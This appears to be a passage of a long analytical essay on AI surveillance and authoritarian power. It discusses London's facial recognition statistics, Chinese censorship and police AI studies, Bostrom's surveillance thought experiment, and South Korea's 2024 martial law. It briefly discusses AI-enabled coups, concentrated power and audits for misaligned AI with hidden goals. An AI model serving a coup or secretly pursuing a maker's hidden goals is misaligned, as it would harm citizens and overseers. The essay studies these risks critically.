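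One recent case suggests that the blind spot can be brief. In September 2025 a live microphone caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and the possibility of living to 150. Few earlier Chinese posts could have prepared a model for that conversation. According to Law, discussion of "150 years old" rose sharply on Chinese platforms before the authorities suppressed it. One WeChat user joked to a colleague about Xi and immortality, and the colleague never received the message.

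China's censorship rules can also make its models less useful. Pan was asking DeepSeek about tickets for a section of the Great Wall, and the whole chat disappeared when Mao Zedong came up. Roberts found that DeepSeek refused to analyse some Chinese legal documents and got others wrong. A police analyst would presumably have the same trouble with the public version, but DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so a government agency could remove the restrictions.

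In *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, Yang argues that better algorithms, more computing power and more data are not enough to solve the data problem. His argument is strongest when the missing information is what people privately think. Even a model that can decode every euphemism on Weibo can't detect an opinion that nobody has expressed. Governments can also gauge opinion in other ways, including confidential polls and petition systems, though frightened people may lie to pollsters too.

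Manipulation of official figures may also continue, since it is a political problem. Roberts suggests that AI could reduce it by letting the government rely less on people who have their own interests. Cameras that report directly to Beijing, for example, could replace reports from officials who want a promotion. But local people usually maintain the cameras, and the red codes in Henan show that local officials can misuse a digital system they control.

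It is less clear that poor information threatens a regime. A commenter on Farrell's post pointed out that the Chinese Communist Party has ruled since 1949, and attributed its survival to a loyal elite and close ties between the party and the army. If that is right, the party never needed especially good data about what people think. Yang's results are good evidence that censorship AI has a weakness, but they don't show that it would bring down a government.

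### How slowly institutions adopt AI

More broadly, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to be as important as electricity and to spread about as slowly, as they argue in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). Researchers invent a method, then companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations change how they work, and each step takes time. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, and the gains were hard to find in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station.

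Narayanan and Kapoor had previously examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most relied on statistical techniques that were decades old. More complex models are harder to test. For example, American hospitals used a tool from the software company Epic to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One cause was that the model had learned from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help predict cases that no doctor has noticed yet. A police model trained on files about existing suspects could fail in the same way, appearing to predict dissent while only reproducing suspicions the police already had.

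Since then, AI has spread quickly by some measures. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) cites a finding that 40 per cent of American employees use AI at work, up from 20 per cent in 2023. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* describes a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, in which nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of its business. Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote in 2025 that AI's effect on real software engineering appeared modest. That assessment now looks outdated, because AI writes most of the code at the major AI companies.

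Survey figures on AI use don't refute this view, because a company counts as an adopter even if only one department uses a chatbot to draft emails. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* notes that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 per cent of users chose one on any given day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that the speed of adoption differs greatly between fields. Programmers widely adopted coding assistants within one to four years, whereas medical systems that match doctors in research often need another three to five years before hospitals use them widely.

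*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the main reply to the historical comparison, which is that electric motors couldn't redesign a factory, but advanced AI might adapt itself to an organisation and solve the problems that delay its own adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the most important limits, such as laws and institutions, lie outside the technology, so improving the AI won't remove them. They acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

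Police forces in autocracies face fewer of those outside limits. A hospital moves carefully because regulators can block a product and patients can sue, whereas a Chinese police bureau has much less to fear from the people it wrongly flags. *AI-empowered safety* (2026), an article in the state magazine *Beijing Review*, described AI as "deeply embedded" in public security and gave it much of the credit for a 12.8 per cent fall in criminal cases in 2025. State media have an obvious reason to credit AI, and the fall may have other causes. *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus* (Mei, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, also finds that the Communist Party increasingly relies on AI for internal security, but warns that this may create new vulnerabilities as it removes old ones.

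Slow adoption is only partly reassuring, because a government can do a lot with old technology, as the authorities in Xinjiang did. Even if police forces take decades to adopt the newest models, they can still link their databases and use the methods that Narayanan and Kapoor found in most of their 50 cases.

The argument also applies much better to bureaucracies than to small groups. In a later essay on misuse, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. They were discussing cyberattacks and biological weapons, but the same is true of a few executives with exclusive access to a powerful model, who could use it without retraining any civil servants. A ruler who wanted an army of robots would still have to buy and deploy them, which could take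 years. The original essay explicitly leaves out military AI, so it is hard to infer from it how long the delay would be.

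## The view that states need these capabilities

Defenders of state use say AI is good at finding people the police can already name, and that a government without such tools leaves its citizens in greater danger. The sceptics' best argument is about guessing what strangers intend to do, a much harder task and one the police less often want done. Defenders also argue that elected governments, not software companies, should decide what the police may do. A few go further and ask whether preventing a catastrophe might one day require far more surveillance than any state has now.

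### Finding people the police already want

London's Metropolitan Police uses live facial recognition more often than any other British force. Its cameras, usually mounted on a van, scan each passing face and compare it with a watchlist. If the software finds a close enough match, it alerts an officer, who decides whether to stop the person. Otherwise the software deletes the scan immediately.

The table combines the Metropolitan Police's annual figures, from *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), with figures from a trial of fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, and a separate trial by the railway police.

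| | Faces scanned | Arrests | Faces scanned per arrest | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | over 3 million | 962 | about 3,100 | 10 |
| Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | over 470,000 | 173 | about 2,700 | 1 |
| Railway police trial, London | over 500,000 | 0 | – | 1 |

More than a quarter of the Met's 962 arrests were of people involved in violence against women and girls. Some of those arrested had avoided the police for years. At the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival, officers caught a man the courts had wanted for almost a decade for harassing a woman. The cameras in Croydon found a woman who had been at large for more than 20 years over a 2004 assault case.

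The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* also links the Croydon cameras to a 10.5 per cent fall in local crime compared with the same months a year earlier. This is weak evidence because there is no comparison with similar places without cameras. Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* describes a fall in murders across London, so Croydon might have become safer without the cameras. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that the railway trial cost £320,000 and led directly to no arrests. Results depend on where the cameras are and who is on the watchlist.

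Critics read the Met's numbers differently. Zoë Garbett, a Green Party member of the London Assembly, points out in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (2026) that in 2025 Met officers arrested 1,130 people after facial recognition alerts and stopped another 925, about 45 per cent of the total, without taking further action.

This is consistent with the Met's tiny number of false alerts because the two sides are counting different things. The Met calls an alert false only if the software picks the wrong person. In the Metropolitan Police's April 2026 statement, *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, its commissioner, Mark Rowley, counted 12 such alerts "last year". Nearly all of the 925 people must therefore have been on the watchlist. Some were probably there because a court had restricted what they could do. At the Carnival,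 for example, officers stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three of them in breach of their conditions. The police regard the other 27 stops as routine checks. In *The Met Police’s use of live facial recognition branded “chilling” by campaigners*, Big Brother Watch argues that the police should stop using the system, partly because most of the people it flagged were not wanted for arrest.

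The Met has the stronger case on accuracy. A dozen mistakes in roughly 2,000 stops is well under 1 per cent. But the mistakes may not fall evenly across racial groups. Eight of the ten false alerts in the annual report involved Black people, and the Met called the sample very small and the imbalance statistically insignificant, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. Whether the imbalance is significant depends on who walked past the cameras and who was on the watchlist. If each false alert had a 50 per cent probability of involving a Black person, eight or more out of ten would do so by chance about one time in 18. At 25 per cent, this would happen less than one time in 1,000.

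A false alert can also be worse than a short delay. In February 2024 the system matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to a picture of his brother. Officers questioned him and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. Another force, Essex Police, paused its cameras after finding possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator.

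Garbett's most useful criticism is about cost and staffing. The Mayor of London told her there are no separate cost figures for live facial recognition, and the Met refused to say how many officers it uses, so it is impossible to tell whether those officers would have caught more people, or more dangerous ones, by other means. She says the arrests are mainly for theft, which is compatible with the Met's figure for violence against women and girls.

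### Who should decide what is allowed

If the law lets the police scan a crowd but the company that supplies the software forbids it, those who defend the authority of elected governments think the company shouldn't have the final say. The same issue arose in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. London's Metropolitan Police use software from NEC, a Japanese company whose directors Londoners can't vote out. Even people who like a supplier's current rules might not like those of its next owner. This argument should also appeal to anyone who worries about powerful AI companies, since a company that can veto what an army or a police force does already has considerable power over the state.

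The argument is most convincing where courts can make a government change its behaviour. In the earlier case of *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal criticised South Wales Police because its rules did not make clear who could be on a watchlist or where the cameras could go. The Met's September 2024 policy addresses both points. It allows live facial recognition only at crime hotspots and places where people go missing, in security operations such as those at major events, or where intelligence suggests a particular person will appear. Officers must also consider whether the cameras might discourage lawful protest.

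Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, argued that this policy still left officers too much discretion. The High Court rejected their challenge in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), holding that the policy's limits were clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions.

One objection is that the law may lag behind what AI makes possible. The Met first tried live facial recognition in 2016, and Parliament has still not passed a law specifically about it. The force wrote its own policy for using it. It used the cameras three times in 2020 and 231 times in 2025, and the government began consulting on a new legal framework only in December 2025. Elected politicians also disagree about the technology. Newham council in east London voted against it in January 2023, and the Met had used it there another 31 times by February 2026.

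The High Court explicitly left aside the merits of facial recognition, and the claimants had not asked whether the policy was proportionate. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) finds that this narrow case left significant questions unanswered. By November 2026, 100 Met officers were testing handheld devices that scan people's faces in the street, according to Big Brother Watch (2026).

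AI can also change what an old rule means in practice. Garbett notes that judges issued many court orders before facial recognition became widespread and may not have foreseen how police would enforce them. One such order banned a convicted stalker, Oghenekaro Adeda, from using software that hid his browsing history. Fourteen months later, police identified him with a facial recognition camera in Lewisham, found a private browser on his device, and he went to prison for breaking the order. His victim may well have been glad of the check. But a restriction that police could once check only occasionally becomes much stricter when cameras help them check it, without anyone voting to change it.

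Defenders can reply that Parliament, not NEC, should fix such gaps. This is right in principle, but until Parliament acts, a supplier's refusal may be one of the few limits on the police. That limit is fragile, because a government can often switch to another supplier or an open-weight model. The argument from democratic authority does not support a government like Russia's, which has exempted its police from restrictions on biometric data.

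### What surveillance a catastrophe might justify

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers what a state would need if it had to prevent every instance of certain crimes, rather than use police cameras to catch people afterward. He imagines that physics had turned out differently and that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A ban on physics research would fail because somebody would rediscover how to make the bomb. Deterrence would fail too, because a few people would use the bomb whatever the punishment.

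His hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines that condition by three features:

1. States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to break the law, particularly in ways that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly oppose.
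2. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when vital national security interests are at stake.
3. People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50 per cent in global GDP that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

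Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. In a world of 8 billion, one in a million is 8,000 people. If each could destroy a city, persuading half of them not to would still leave 4,000. He therefore thinks the only general protection against weapons this easy to make is a police force that can stop almost every attempt in advance.

Bostrom's example is the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones, and AI classifies what the wearer is doing. When something looks suspicious, a human officer watches the feed and can send a drone or a police unit. Bostrom calculates that monitoring the whole world would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of global GDP.

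The sceptics' arithmetic about false positives applies here too. If the system wrongly flagged 1 per cent of 8 billion people, it would flag 80 million, or 10,000 for each of the 8,000 plotters. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Even that ratio would require a false positive rate of about one in 10,000. However, the tags would be used to detect people building a weapon, which is easier to recognise than an intention to protest.

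Bostrom warns that such a system could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on every part of life. People who knew that everything they said was recorded might become guarded and conventional. Building the system in advance and leaving it mostly switched off would still create what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government could switch it on. But waiting is also risky, since the system would take years to build and a new weapon might come with only days or hours of warning. He suggests requiring several independent parties to approve any use of the system, but leaves open how likely this is to work.

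He reaches no overall verdict and says almost nothing about the objections to surveillance, which he considers important but already well known. According to a summary of Hanson (2018) in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and emphasises the dangers of relying too much on governance.

Bostrom's argument justifies only the ability to stop acts that nearly everyone condemns. That doesn't extend to stopping protest, and it hardly requires using cameras to catch shoplifters. Domestic surveillance would also do little about a weapon that gave states a strong reason to attack first. Preventing such an attack would take effective global governance, possibly by a single dominant superpower. Caplan feared that a world government could make totalitarianism last, and Bostrom accepts that political progress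 might end if the wrong ideology captured one. He suggests starting with narrower measures, such as background checks for staff in certain laboratories and closer monitoring of companies that make DNA to order. These would protect against fewer dangers but wouldn't require people to wear cameras.

### Whether concentrated power would reduce other risks

A similar argument applies to AI itself. 80,000 Hours considers three ways concentrated power could make the world safer. A sole developer of advanced AI would have no competitor to race against, so it would have less reason to neglect safety. If one country held all the power, there could be no war between great powers. And if only one actor had access to dangerous capabilities, terrorists would be much less likely to use AI to make a biological weapon.

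80,000 Hours replies that regulation, international agreements and better technical safety could reduce the same dangers without a benevolent dictator. Some measures help with both problems. An audit for hidden goals, for example, could expose either a misaligned AI system or one that secretly serves its maker. The most important reply is that if the winner of the race will hold all the power, every competitor has more reason to take risks and sabotage the others. The world would have to get through that dangerous period before it got the promised safety. 80,000 Hours considers it unclear whether concentrating power would make the other risks from AI better or worse overall.

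### What both sides accept

In court, Thompson and Carlo did not claim that live facial recognition is unlawful in principle or that the police have no power to use it, and they did not challenge its use at major public events as such. Big Brother Watch says, "We all want police to have the tools they need to cut crime", though it calls live facial recognition Orwellian. Garbett wants the Met to stop using it immediately, but she would let Parliament permit it for the most serious and urgent crimes.

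The police and the government accept that facial recognition needs limits. Rowley defends the technology by citing the Met's safeguards, but warns Parliament against over-regulation. In January 2026 the government promised both 40 more camera vans and a dedicated legal framework. The data protection regulator accepts both sides' main points. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* quotes Keaney, an official at the regulator, as saying both that there are "clear arguments" that the technology helps police prevent and detect crime and that a false match can lead to a wrongful arrest.

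Most of the remaining disagreement in Britain is about how serious a crime must be to justify the cameras. Compromise is difficult because a camera used only to find murderers still has to scan everyone who walks past.

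## Does AI surveillance reduce protest?

Comparing heavily watched cities with lightly watched ones can't show whether AI surveillance reduces protest, because police buy cameras and software where they expect trouble. A restive city can have both more facial recognition and more protests than a quiet one, even if the technology reduces protest. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), the most careful attempt to address this problem, matched unrest in China during the 2010s with what local police were buying at the time, and used the weather to help separate cause from effect.

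### When Chinese police buy facial recognition

The economists took their record of unrest from GDELT, a database that uses software to extract events from news reports around the world. It lists 9,267 episodes in China between 2014 and 2020. For purchases, they searched almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 to find those with companies that make facial recognition. They separated contracts with the police and other security agencies from those with buyers such as hospitals, schools and public banks. In one contract, from August 2018, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

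They then compared 344 prefectures, the areas just below provinces, quarter by quarter. The average prefecture had 2.4 episodes of unrest a quarter, but a few had far more, so the standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 18.5. A rise in unrest of one standard deviation was followed in the next quarter by roughly 0.7 extra police contracts for facial recognition, or about 0.20 standard deviations, when the average was 1.7 contracts. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest and peaked in the quarter after it, which suggests that police were mostly reacting to it.

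The economists adjusted for local income, population and government revenue, but something else could still cause both unrest and purchases. They therefore looked at unrest that the weather had helped to cause. They started with 18 weather measurements, including rain, thunder, wind and visibility, and used a statistical procedure to choose the combinations that best predicted unrest. Weather alone predicted it poorly. It mattered mainly on days with unrest elsewhere in China, when a thunderstorm might keep people at home in one city while people in a drier one went out to protest. Police budgets don't affect the weather, so if purchases rise after this kind of unrest, the unrest is probably the reason.

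The effect measured this way was 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations, which is probably too high. The procedure splits the data at random, and when the economists repeated it with 100 different splits, the median estimate was 0.24, close to the simpler one.

Police in prefectures prone to unrest also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying facial recognition, police departments hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the new hires worked at desks instead of on patrol.

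### Whether the purchases worked

The economists couldn't simply check whether unrest fell after police bought the software, because police buy it where unrest is already high and unrest tends to persist from one quarter to the next. Instead they asked whether the same unrest-prone weather led to less unrest in prefectures that already had more police AI. Without the adjustments for place and time, their equation is:

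unrest = β₁ × police AI + β₂ × weather + β₃ × (police AI × weather)

β₂ is the effect of unrest-prone weather in a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, and its estimate is 0.92. β₃ is the change in that effect when the police have one standard deviation more AI, and its estimate is −0.23. The extra AI therefore cut the effect of the weather by a quarter, from 0.92 to 0.69 standard deviations, or from about 17 extra episodes of unrest to about 13.

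The table gives this result and the comparisons that the economists ran alongside it. The ranges come from different sets of adjustments.

| One standard deviation more of | Cut in the effect of unrest-prone weather | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Police facial recognition | 25–29% | Borderline |
| Police facial recognition combined with cameras | 62–70% | Yes |
| Police cameras alone | No clear cut | No |
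| Facial recognition bought by other agencies | About 5% | No |
| Unrest in the previous quarter | About 1% | No |

The economists describe the combined effect of software and cameras as a one-half reduction, which cautiously summarizes their estimates. Cameras alone may do little because police can film a crowd without learning who is in it. The result for other agencies makes it less likely that the pattern arises simply because better-run cities have both more AI and less unrest.

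Martin Beraja told MIT's news office that the technology seems to be "effective in chilling unrest" (Dizikes, 2023, *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*). This is a fair reading, but the evidence for it is weaker than it first looks.

One problem is that the amount of police AI, unlike the weather, isn't random. A police chief who buys facial recognition after a riot may also recruit informers or pay protesters to go home. The economists tested whether past unrest, local leaders' hopes of promotion or police hiring could explain the result, and none of them did. But procurement records don't show everything else a police chief does in response to unrest.

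The statistical evidence is also somewhat fragile. The result for police AI narrowly misses the usual 5 per cent significance threshold in two of the four versions of the analysis. The difference between police AI and other agencies' AI is even less certain, and could be due to chance according to a rough calculation that treats the two estimates as independent.

The 25 per cent fall is in the effect of the weather on protests, not in the number of protests. In average weather, the same model shows almost no difference. One standard deviation more police AI is associated with about 0.15 fewer episodes a quarter, or 6 per cent of the average, and with the full set of adjustments this is indistinguishable from zero. Places with more unrest buy more AI, so this comparison probably understates the benefit to the police. Still, it suggests that facial recognition matters mostly when a protest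 is already likely.

Only a quarter of the episodes of unrest in the data were protests. The others were public demands, such as calls for a change of policy, and threats, such as a threat to boycott. If the police forces with the most AI also keep the most protests out of the news, the data would show less unrest even if AI deterred nobody from protesting. The economists reply that Chinese censors have generally left news of local unrest alone, and that the results are similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity. This makes censorship a less likely explanation, but doesn't rule out the possibility that police suppressed news of all three.

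The rest of the study is about the companies that sell the technology. In the two years after winning its first police contract in a restive prefecture, a firm produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49 per cent, and some of these were for commercial customers. It also became more likely to export. Repression therefore helps to pay for better technology, which police can then buy. The economists call this loop "AI-tocracy" and argue that it could entrench an autocratic regime, but they explicitly do not claim that China's political stability comes mainly from AI, at least so far. They also didn't measure how secure the government is, and many local disputes presumably never threatened it.

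### Finding the organisers

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, reaches a similar conclusion from a much larger count of protests. It uses image recognition to find surveillance cameras in 8.2 million street-view pictures from China, and compares their locations with those of 136,330 protests. Cities with more capacity for facial recognition had fewer protests, especially if they also had many cameras. Camera density alone made no reliable difference to a city's total. Protests were rarer within 200 metres of the most closely watched places, but there were signs that some had moved 200 to 400 metres away.

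The paper's explanation is that a visible camera makes people avoid the spot it covers, while facial recognition lets the police identify organisers and stop them before a crowd forms. The facial recognition result is a correlation, so it could have other causes. But police tend to buy the technology after unrest, which would make cities that have it look more prone to unrest, not less, so that bias can't explain the finding.

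Police can stop an organiser without predicting anything. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt*, studied the Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that China has built in phases since the early 2000s. Its first phase connected population databases to identity scanners in hotels, internet cafés, stations and airports. When a blacklisted petitioner booked a train to Beijing to complain to the central government, the system alerted police in the petitioner's home area, who sent officers to stop the journey. Privacy International's *Facial recognition changes power balance of protests* describes a newer version in Moscow, where police reportedly use facial recognition to arrest people who may be on their way to a demonstration.

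A second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties and city districts, in three waves between 2008 and 2012. Xu compared detentions of political activists in these places with detentions elsewhere, before and after the cameras arrived. On average, each pilot county detained about 0.1 more activists a year than it otherwise would have; the average for all counties was 0.13. When Xu left out Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where repression is heaviest, the lower estimate was 0.04, about a third of that average.

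Places that completed the first phase early increased their spending on police and courts by 4 to 12 per cent more than other places did, while their welfare spending grew less. In Xu's theory, a government that can't tell determined opponents from mildly dissatisfied people has to keep all of them content with pensions and public services. Once it can identify the determined ones, it can jail them and spend less on everyone else. If this is right, surveillance can harm people who have never thought of protesting.

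Xu's evidence is about arrests, however, and more arrests don't prove fewer protests. The figures come from human-rights groups' lists of prisoners, which are surely incomplete. Much of the Golden Shield Project also involved no AI, since facial recognition came late. By 2017 the pilot counties were detaining no more activists than other counties. Xu suggests that the police may have already jailed most dissidents, which would mean they had succeeded, or that dissidents may have learned to hide, which would mean the police had lost their advantage.

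It is therefore hard to say how long the effect lasts. Beraja and colleagues counted unrest by quarter, so a protest that moved from one week to the next would usually still appear in their figures. But a protest that people put off for two years would look the same as one that the police had prevented for good. Their data end in 2020, two years before the White Paper protests.

### People who keep quiet

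Surveillance can also reduce protest without any arrests if people expect to be arrested. *Surveillance Silences the Informed* (Karpa, 2026) describes a November 2023 survey of 5,025 people in Kazakhstan, where the government monitors internet traffic and had crushed large protests less than two years earlier. A survey company asked politically sensitive questions, including whether it is justified to join protests for political change. One randomly chosen group first read a short reminder that the government could see what they did online.

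The reminder raised the share of "prefer not to answer" responses by 3.3 percentage points. It made no difference to a harmless question about working more than 50 hours a week, so it hadn't simply put people off the survey. Almost the whole effect was among people who followed foreign news, who were otherwise the most willing to answer. Their refusals rose by 6.1 points, compared with 0.9 for everyone else. A third group read that encryption protected their responses, but this didn't make them more open, perhaps because few people in Kazakhstan would believe it.

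An effect of 3.3 points is small, but the reminder was only a few sentences long, and everyone in the survey already lived under surveillance. The experiment tested the effect of thinking about surveillance, so it doesn't show what would happen if surveillance disappeared. Declining to answer a stranger is also much easier than giving up a protest about unpaid wages. The result is most worrying for organisers, who need to know that other people share their views and may hear less from the people who know most. It is also a problem for the government, whose opinion polls will overstate its popularity.

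### Protest and survival across dictatorships

The studies above each cover one country. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) compares dictatorships around the world between 2001 and 2017. It combines expert ratings of six practices, including monitoring and censoring social media and shutting down the internet, into a single score. None of the six is specific to AI, and some need very little technology.

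In an average year, a dictatorship had a 58 per cent chance of at least one anti-government protest. When a regime's digital repression score rose by one point, which is a large increase, its chance of a protest the next year fell by 4 to 6 percentage points. Over the period, this effect weakened, but the effect on the number of protests grew stronger, so it is unclear whether digital repression was becoming more effective.

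In the same regimes, torture and political killings increased along with digital repression, which suggests that governments used the new tools to choose their victims, not to replace violence. The effects of digital repression and violence are hard to separate, as in Cambodia. After a fraudulent election in 2013, its government temporarily blocked Facebook, closed internet cafés and set up a "Cyber War Team", and protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017. But it had also used brute force against the protesters.

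The evidence that digital repression helps regimes survive is much weaker. Dictatorships with higher scores were less likely to fall, by about 1.3 percentage points a year for each point on the scale. That would be a big difference, since the average risk was under 4 per cent, but it wasn't statistically significant under two other standard methods. When a given regime increased its own digital repression, the effect on its risk of falling was close to zero. The same three political scientists subtitled their 2020 magazine essay, *The Digital Dictators*, "How Technology Strengthens Autocracy", a claim their own figures support for protest but hardly for survival.

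Digital repression may still protect dictators. Only 41 regimes collapsed in the period, which is too few to detect a modest effect, and the data stop before many governments had much facial recognition. Protest also brought down 23 per cent of the dictatorships that fell between 2001 and 2017, up from 16 per cent in the second half of the twentieth century, so a tool that reduces protest ought to help dictators somewhat. But it may not help enough to keep them in power. Tunisia's old regime had the third-highest score of all, above China's, and protesters overthrew it in 2011.

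### Iran

Iran also scored high for digital repression, and it had protests in every year from 2000 to 2017. The dress-code cameras and the uprising of January 2026 came later. People kept protesting after the killings that ended the uprising. On 16 September 2026, the fourth anniversary of Mahsa Amini's death after her arrest by the morality police, shopkeepers in several western cities closed their businesses and security forces deployed. This account comes from Iran International's *Security forces deploy as shops in western Iran strike* (2026), which relies on videos and messages sent to the broadcaster. Authorities can identify the owner of a closed shop without facial recognition, so these protesters can't have been counting on anonymity.

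Iran has had mass protests despite surveillance. Surveillance may still have reduced them, since nobody knows how many more people would have protested without it. A drop of about 5 percentage points in the yearly chance of protest, like the average that Frantz and colleagues found, would be almost impossible to notice in a country with so much anger at its government.

Identifying protesters may matter more once a protest is over. Reuters' *Iran’s wartime hunt for protesters at home and abroad* (October 2026) described the search for participants as the start of a new era of repression. The same month, Mai Sato, the UN's special rapporteur on Iran, reported mass arrests, executions and internet blackouts, according to *UN Rapporteur Exposes Iran Regime’s Escalating Repression, Executions, and Internet Blackouts* (Aslani, 2026), an article on a website that opposes the government. Governments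 carried out mass arrests long before AI, so these reports don't prove that the technology made the difference. But police can use footage from a demonstration to find someone's home weeks later, which gives people who know this another reason to stay away from the next one.

A government that cuts most of its people off from the internet also loses the posts and messages it could have monitored. When Iran's leaders imposed the blackouts, they apparently considered it more urgent to stop people communicating than to keep monitoring them.

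The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024) argues that Chinese surveillance is formidable because it combines technology with the Communist Party's organisation, and that other autocracies won't get the same results by importing the equipment. If so, findings from China probably overstate how much the same cameras would reduce protest elsewhere.

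## Can a government replace the people who might refuse its orders?

A camera can identify the organiser of a protest, but police officers still have to arrest her, and they may decide not to. When Soviet hardliners attempted a coup in August 1991, officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup soon collapsed. Refusal doesn't always work. In 1989, Xu Qinxian, commander of China's 38th Group Army, refused to lead his soldiers against the protesters in Beijing. He went to prison, and other officers led the troops in.

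Warnings about AI-enabled coups and about gradual disempowerment both rest on the assumption that machines could take over the work of people who might refuse a government's orders. How much difference that would make depends on what these people do when given an illegal order, and on which parts of their work AI can already do.

### One night in Seoul

In a recent and unusually well-documented case, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law at 22:27 on 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly. The Assembly had the constitutional power to demand that he lift martial law, so the outcome depended on whether enough lawmakers could get inside and vote before soldiers removed them.

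Won's *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (2025) names several officers who obstructed the operation. Helicopters carrying the troops needed permission from Colonel Kim Moon-sang to cross Seoul's airspace. He refused at 22:46, and twice more, because nobody would tell him clearly what the flight was for. The helicopters landed at 23:40, about 40 minutes late. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, who had orders to bring the lawmakers out, told his troops to wait on the far side of a bridge. The Diplomat's *The Martial Law Crisis* (2025) describes an airborne brigade commander who kept the live ammunition in his possession and told his soldiers to avoid contact with civilians. At 1:02 the lawmakers voted to demand an end to martial law, and the troops withdrew soon afterwards.

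Military lawyers objected too. When a commander ordered troops to seize the servers of the National Election Commission, his legal director, Colonel Yoon Bi-na, and all six of her colleagues told him it would be illegal. The Army's 1st Corps stayed in its barracks after its own lawyer gave similar advice, while other corps sent troops. The deputy head of the intelligence service, Hong Jang-won, took a call from the president and ignored the order to help arrest politicians.

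Other people stalled. The Korea Times (2024) reported that soldiers who had arrived at the election commission put off seizing the servers by eating instant noodles at a nearby convenience store, and that a member of parliament said this sort of passive resistance was why the servers were not removed.

More people obeyed orders that night than this list suggests. The Constitutional Court found that troops did enter the election commission, where they took duty officers' phones and filmed the computer systems, according to an unofficial translation, *Full English Translation of the Constitutional Court’s Ruling on the Impeachment*. Won includes the national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, among those who resisted, because he didn't carry out the arrests. But police placed about 300 officers around the Assembly's entrances, and the Constitutional Court later removed Cho for carrying out orders he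 knew were unlawful, according to the Star Tribune's *South Korea's Constitutional Court removes police chief over martial law involvement*. He also received a 12-year prison sentence.

It is hard to say how much the refusals mattered. The Constitutional Court credited the quick vote to both the resistance of citizens and the "restrained conduct of the military and police". Lawmakers climbed fences, and they and ordinary citizens barricaded the entrances. A criminal court sentenced Yoon to life in prison in February 2026, and he has appealed. The court thought his plan was not very sophisticated. Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea* adds that the judges counted efforts to limit live ammunition and physical force among the reasons to spare him the death penalty, so some of the restraint may have come from the planners. Still, without Colonel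 Kim the helicopters would have arrived at about 23:00, two hours before the vote, and Yoon was telling commanders to break down the door and drag lawmakers out before they had a quorum.

Most of these officers did something modest. Kim asked what the flight was for, as he presumably would have on any other night, and got no proper answer. He didn't have to decide whether martial law was constitutional, which took the country's highest court four months. An automated airspace system could also require an explanation for each flight. It could instead give military flights priority during martial law, and then the helicopters would have landed on time. Somebody would have to choose between those rules years in advance, without knowing which president would benefit.

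The case also helps explain Davidson's claim to AXRP that a tenth of military systems could carry out a coup if the other nine tenths did nothing. In Seoul, soldiers could resist effectively by doing nothing, because Yoon had too few people who were willing to act. A president with even a few hundred machines that would break down doors on command would have had much less reason to worry about soldiers who stalled.

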